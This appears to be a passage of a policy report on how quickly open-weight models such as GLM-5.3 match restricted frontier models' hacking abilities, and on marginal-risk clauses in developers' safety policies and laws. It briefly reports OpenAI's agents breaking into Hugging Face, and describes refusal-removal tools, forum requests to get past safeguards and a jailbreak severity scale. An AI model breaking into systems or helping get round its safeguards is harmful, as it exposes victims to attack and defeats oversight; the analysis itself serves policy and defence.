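Exploit development was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that models with similar abilities "have now arrived." Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and has an interest in making Z.ai's open-weight models look dangerous. But the claim has some credibility because it also makes Anthropic's restricted model look less special.

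GLM-5.3 hasn't caught up with the newest closed models. In Irregular's tests of multistage attacks, it completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, a record for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times, though the scenarios weren't identical. Kimi K3, which had set an earlier record for open-weight models, scored 32% on ExploitBench in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

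Even an estimate of less than five months may overstate how long the restriction held. Within weeks, GPT-5.5, which the public could pay to use, matched an early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated network. An attacker would have had to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards, but would not have had to wait for an open-weight model.

Lambert gives a longer delay of 6 to 18 months, partly because he starts counting when a capability exists inside a closed lab, while AISI and the others count from public release. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model can warn people before release, giving them more time to prepare.

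Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. In April, Lambert guessed that a model like Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters and need around 100 high-end processors, at a cost of about $10,000 a day. He stressed that this was a rough guess, but concluded that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. However, GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If hardware needs and cost fell in proportion to size, Lambert's guess would imply that GLM-5.3 needs about four processors at $400 a day, which a small criminal group could afford.

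Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the leading models' performance within a year. So a restriction can last a few months against a well-funded group but about a year against someone with only a gaming computer.

### Do people who lose access switch?

If another model is available, some people will switch to it, but there is very little evidence about how many.

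Lawful users are easier to observe. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reports that the suspension in June raised concerns about how reliable American AI services were. Such concerns give businesses a reason to switch to an open-weight model, which no government can turn off, but they don't show that many did. At least one defender used an open-weight model in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

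Most of the evidence about criminals is anecdotal. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get an AI model to help with scam calls despite its safeguards. Another user recommended a tool that removes refusals from open-weight models. Critics of restrictions predict this kind of switching, although nobody knows whether the person took the advice.

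According to the same report, Hugging Face, which also hosts open-weight models for download, listed over 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. These counts don't show how many people use the models or for what, since users can run them on their own computers without an internet connection. Some use them for legitimate security research.

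Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites two of Anthropic's reports, one of them about the first espionage campaign in which AI did much of the hacking. The attackers in those cases used Claude even though they could have downloaded open-weight models, probably because those were still worse at this work or harder to set up. Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 changes this. He expects criminals to value a capable model they can run without a company watching them more than a somewhat better one they can't get.

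Threat reports can't show how often people switch models after a restriction. If Anthropic bans a hacker, it can't see whether he gives up or carries on with GLM-5.2. When a company does find that a hacker used several models, it usually can't tell how much each one contributed, or whether he turned to the others because of a restriction. He might have used them all from the start because one was better at code and another at writing emails. The reports also miss people who only run models on their own machines, so they probably underestimate the use of open-weight models.

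Researchers would learn more by following the same group of attackers before and after a restriction. The withdrawal of Fable 5 was a poor opportunity to do this, because the model had been out for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it.

### What the delay is worth

A delay gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before most attackers have the tools to exploit them. AISI calls this "preparation time." In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner similarly argues that society should use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to adapt. She thinks trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading will mostly fail.

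A delay helps more when defenders repair flaws quickly. If they repaired 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month, 92% would remain after Z.ai's two-week delay (0.85^0.5) and 44% after five months (0.85⁵). The repair rate is invented, but the example illustrates why a two-week delay is mostly useful for testing the model and its safeguards, while a delay of several months can make software considerably safer.

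A fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it, and publishing it can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A restriction that helps defenders find thousands of flaws can therefore create a new danger if updates reach users slowly. Software companies would gain more from a restriction if they also delivered fixes sooner after publishing them.

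While it lasts, a delay also makes attacks more expensive and more difficult, because attackers have to use weaker models and supply the missing skill themselves. This benefit can disappear quickly once an open-weight model catches up, and attackers may then pay less than they would have paid for the restricted model. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that an attempt at its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the two Claude models that GLM-5.2 had matched or trailed. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19, but it didn't get as far.

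The main drawback of a restriction is that many defenders lose access too. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed companies. Z.ai was promoting its own product, but Katie Moussouris had made much the same complaint about Fable 5's safeguards, and small teams do maintain a lot of important software. An approved company gets months to repair its systems with the best model available, while a small hospital may get no help until attackers have a similar model.

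Lambert calls the delay between closed and open-weight models "a total blessing," because it gives people time to watch what the leading models can do while still letting others build on open ones. But he opposes a general ban on open-weight models. He argues that a country with such a ban would lose its influence over the technology, and that another country would build the models anyway. He also thinks it's untenable to depend on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure, and that strong open-weight models make it easier for outsiders to assess the danger. He would rather governments monitor narrow capabilities such as hacking, and regulate them if necessary. When GLM-5.3 came out, he wrote in a post, quoted on the website traeai, that the spread of very strong hacking capabilities was inevitable.

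His case against a ban is stronger than his case that the danger was manageable. The argument that only a few people could afford to run a Mythos-like model looks much weaker after GLM-5.3. And although outsiders can study an open-weight model more easily, they can't recall it if they find it too dangerous.

Others want dangerous capabilities to stay restricted for longer. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities," because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't adapt within a week the way a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Delangue may be right about organizations that have good security staff and install updates automatically. Papadatos's point seems more important for the many that don't,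 since a defense used elsewhere doesn't protect them.

But restricting a single model won't give enough time to a hospital that needs two years to replace its old systems. The hospital has only until another company releases a model good enough to break into those systems, and the developer of the restricted model has no say over when that happens.

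## How do safety policies and laws treat a capability that other models already have?

Several developers have safety policies under which they may relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, on the grounds that keeping them would no longer protect anyone. This argument rests on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, which is harder to assess than it looks. The law is much less clear on whether a competitor's release justifies weaker safeguards.

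### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk existing without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applies this idea to open-weight models, examining how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search.

The answer can change completely with the baseline. In an invented example, a criminal group has a 12% chance of carrying out an attack with a new open-weight model.

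| What the group could use instead | Its chance of success without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine and ordinary security tools | 2% | 10 points |
| A closed model with safeguards | 5% | 7 points |
| The best existing open-weight model | 10% | 2 points |

A critic of the release would cite the 10-point increase over a search engine, while the developer would cite the 2-point increase over the older open-weight model, and both would be right. If the group can already download the older model, the release raises its chance of success only slightly. The risk still isn't low, because the group is now six times as likely to succeed as it was with a search engine.

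The closed model is the trickiest baseline. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since people can bypass their safeguards. If the group could easily bypass them, its 5% with the closed model would be higher and the new model would add less. If the developer offered the closed model only to vetted partners, the group couldn't use it, so that model wouldn't belong in the table.

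Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the risk from open models. The assessor identifies the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defenses, looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily new defenses could deal with it, and states her assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they checked were incomplete by this standard. On their own, those six studies didn't show that open models had made anything more dangerous, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

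Kapoor and colleagues found a low marginal risk from open models that search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They found a considerable risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open models let people without any skill make them. The conclusion about vulnerabilities assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs checking again now that anyone can download a model that writes browser exploits.

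Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. Marginal risk alone, whether low or high, is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model.

### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI considered what other models could already do when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues had found that even after extra training in biology and hacking, gpt-oss did worse than o3 and at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger threshold in both fields.

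These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Three outside expert groups had reviewed the method and recommended changes, and OpenAI said it adopted many of them.

The comparison with o3 is the better argument for the release. It suggests that gpt-oss was below a fixed danger level, which would be true even if no other company had published a model. The comparison with other open-weight models shows only that gpt-oss added little to the danger they already posed. The next developer can make the same argument with gpt-oss included in the baseline.

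*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm a model could do later, because users may train it further. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison. It also reserves the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones. The problem with this rule is that it would have excluded GLM-5.3, which trailed the best closed models in August 2026 but roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of Chrome exploits. The public had never had access to Mythos Preview, so GLM-5.3 may have added a lot to what attackers could do.

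### Scoring a bypass against what attackers already have

The same reasoning appears in the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, after Fable 5 returned. It rates bypasses from 0 (informational) through 1 (low), 2 (medium) and 3 (high) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four scores:

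- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique

Anthropic measures the capability gain from a bypass against scanners, public collections of exploits and similar resources. Its June outline of the scale explicitly included weaker AI models among these resources. A bypass gets the top score of 4 for capability gain if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. It scores lower if many of the answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

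If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Anthropic might assign a higher level if, for example, a narrow and unreliable bypass had revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw that became public in December 2021. In its example, someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find the flaw. The bypass would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the same bypass would be merely informational.

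Anthropic applies a similar test to Fable 5's classifiers, which are meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. Anthropic considers searches for easier ones low-risk, although it still blocks many of them as a safety margin. The distinction makes sense because defenders gain a lot from finding flaws, and attackers could find the easy ones anyway. But a classifier can't predict how hard the flaws in a large program will be to find. Which flaws count as easy to find also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

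The scale, like Anthropic's test of Amazon's report, can make a bypass look harmless when testers have tried it only on easy tasks. Based on the results Anthropic published, Amazon's bypass would score zero for capability gain, and the scoring would stop before anyone checked how many other tasks the bypass worked for.

The security company 0DIN scores a bypass as more severe if it works on several companies' models, whereas Anthropic scores it as less severe if other models can already provide what it unlocks. The two approaches are compatible because 0DIN measures how widely the method works and Anthropic measures how much its result adds. But a developer could make the same bypass look serious or trivial by choosing which scoring system to use.

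Before Anthropic released its scale, governments and developers had no common way to describe how serious a bypass is. Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism.

### What developers' policies allow

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI developers' published safety policies. Thirteen organizations had one by October 2025, and at least six of these policies allowed for comparisons with competitors' models. The table describes the versions the paper reviewed.

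| Developer and version | How other models count |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable ones. |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust its protection against theft if public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities. |
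| Meta, February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger. This prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless competitor's.

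Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In 2023, it allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. The general clause in the table dates from October 2024. Version 3, published in February 2026, removed Anthropic's commitment to pause development unilaterally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its commitments still depend partly on what competitors can do.

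Reviewers disagree about when Google DeepMind introduced the idea. Stelling and colleagues write that the September 2025 version was the first to let the company justify deployment by comparing its risks with competitors'. But Williams and colleagues quote a line from the previous version under which Google DeepMind's adoption of its protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The previous version therefore already contained some form of the idea, though the newer one spells out how it applies to security.

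Read literally, Meta's definition means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would be "critical," because the other would be enough for the catastrophe to happen. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

Some of the same policies also use fixed baselines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's biology threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. A competitor's release can change which safeguards OpenAI requires for a "High" model, but it can't take the model back below "High." The public can therefore at least see that the company is relaxing the safeguards on a model it still considers dangerous.

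### What the law requires

In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories promise to keep the severe risks from their models "acceptable" and must define measurable risk levels based on what those models can do. A competitor's release might change which safeguards count as adequate, even though it doesn't change what a signatory's model can do.

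Williams and colleagues think the Code lets developers compare their models with open-weight ones when deciding how well to protect their weights from theft. This is sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model that is no more capable than one anybody can download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison for safeguards against misuse. One of the colleagues, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the ambiguity is probably in the Code itself.

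California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model such as Claude or GPT). A developer can therefore claim this exclusion if the information is in a textbook or on a public website, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

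But SB 53 largely lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, though it's unclear what counts as a violation. If a company's framework allows it to match a competitor's weaker safeguards, doing so presumably wouldn't violate the framework.

Courts may be less lenient when deciding damages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who works in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to make him fatally ill. Each mine's owner could argue that the man would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company might also find it hard to argue that a harm was unforeseeable if it had recognized the risk and then weakened its safeguards because a competitor had weaker ones. Williams and colleagues didn't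 do a full legal analysis, so these are only possible outcomes.

### If every developer points to the others

The main objection to these clauses is that they let the least careful developer set the standard. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, its competitors can lower theirs, and each can truthfully say that it added little to the risk. Williams and colleagues compare this to an airline asking a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because another airline has had more deaths.

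Comparing a new system's safety with the state of the art can be reasonable. European transport rules use a principle called GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But regulators keep dangerous trains off the tracks, so the existing systems are already fairly safe. Nobody does this for AI models worldwide, so a developer may be comparing its model with the most dangerous one on the market.

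That model may come from a company with very low standards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and its grades rely heavily on judgment, but the differences are too large to ignore.

Standards can also fall without any single reckless release. If each new model increases the risk by 5% over the most dangerous model already available, the risk roughly doubles after 15 models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may hide this kind of increase, and that developers use different baselines.

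Marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is enormous. In the forum discussion *marginal risk is bs*, a commenter argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. The reply imagines three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of the first two causes it is

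1 − 0.2² = 96%

The third developer raises the chance of a disaster from 96% to 99.2%, so its marginal risk is only 3.2 points, about 31 times smaller than the total. Each of the three could say the same about itself, yet a disaster would be almost certain. Real risks aren't independent like this, and nobody knows the true percentages, but the example shows why a company can't establish that its model is acceptably safe just by showing that it adds little risk.

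A company may also be wrong that its model adds little risk. To use such a clause properly, it has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. But companies often keep details of their safeguards secret, and they struggle to measure even their own models. A company that wants to cut costs also has an incentive to overestimate its competitor's model and underestimate the safeguards.

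Even if the company gets both right, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same:

1. Attackers know that the competitor's model can help them.
2. They can switch to it easily.
3. They gain nothing from using the two models together.

The first two are doubtful, since an attacker may know only the more famous model or may not be able to run an open-weight one. The third is probably false in many cases, since models have different strengths and an attacker can use each for what it does best. The argument also doesn't apply to accidents. If a chatbot encourages some of its users to harm themselves, a second chatbot that does the same will harm more people, even though the first was already available.

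### Is this already happening?

Decent evidence suggests that safety commitments are getting weaker, but there is much less evidence that comparisons with competitors are the reason. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest overall score was 34% and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders have no baseline for noticing a slow increase in the risk a company accepts.

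Two of the companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their policies during the study and weakened some of their commitments without clearly explaining why. For example, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but its revised policy says instead that it might give outsiders fuller versions of its publications. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments.

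Anthropic introduced its general version of the clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within about six months. The companies may have copied each other or reacted to the same competitive pressure. Williams and colleagues describe no case of a company invoking its clause to lower a safeguard. The collapse in standards they fear is plausible, and the clauses make it easier, but the evidence doesn't show that the clauses have caused one.

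Published policies are also an imperfect guide to what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company's internal rules may be stronger than its public promises, or the reverse. They also credit Anthropic for explaining its February change at length, which at least lets critics dispute the reasons.

### When restricting one model protects nobody

The clauses address a real problem. If attackers can easily get the same help from another model, a company that keeps a strict safeguard turns away honest users and prevents very little harm. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its policy that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Stelling and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue to use weaker safeguards.

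Companies benefit from this argument, but it can still be right. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over flaws that an older Claude model could also find. More people may also use models with weak safeguards if careful companies lose customers to careless ones.

The argument for relaxing a restriction because other models already have the capability is strongest when many public models do the specific task equally well with a plain request. It is much weaker when the other model needs a bypass, costs more, or succeeds less often. It also doesn't justify lowering all of a model's safeguards in a field. For example, if a competitor's model can find simple security flaws, a developer has a good reason to let its own model find them, but not to let it help with a complete attack on a network.

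### Rules that could address both problems

The simplest improvement is for developers to report risk against two baselines: the world before modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that they state which of the two they are using. In the invented example of the criminal group, the developer would report that its model adds 10 points to what a search engine offers and 2 points to what the best open-weight model offers. The first figure would show how far the danger has grown, and the second how much a restriction could still prevent.

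A fixed baseline alone would be a poor guide to what a company should restrict. As models improve, nearly all of them will greatly outperform the tools of 2021. A company that restricted every capability beyond that level would eventually block help that anyone could get from a free model. The fixed baseline is better for deciding when society as a whole needs to act on the risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

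Another proposal is for companies to use the same thresholds. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue that thresholds now differ so much that outsiders can't easily tell whether a model has crossed one or compare what companies require. For hacking and biology, they base common thresholds on expected harm, which depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. They also consider how the developer releases the model, so a capability that is acceptable behind good safeguards could be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download. They acknowledge that some of the evidence needed to set the numbers is missing.

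Common thresholds would prevent a company from choosing one that suits it, but a company could still ignore them. In its June post, Anthropic therefore called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. A government could, for example, require vetted access for every new model that exploits previously unknown flaws above a certain rate. No company could then gain customers by dropping the restriction, and users wouldn't lose a capability in one model while a competitor kept selling it. Anthropic would benefit from such a rule, since it already restricts its strongest models, but so would any other company that wants to be careful without losing business.

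Such a rule couldn't recall open-weight models already downloaded, and an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights at home. A threshold below the level of GLM-5.3 would mostly take capabilities away from law-abiding users. The threshold would therefore have to be clearly above the best model anyone can download, and regulators would have to raise it as open-weight models improved.

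The baseline would still move under this arrangement, and total risk could still grow. But a regulator would decide when to move the baseline, using the same tests for every company and publishing its reasons. Under current policies, each developer decides this for its own product, usually with limited knowledge of its competitors' models and a financial interest in the answer.
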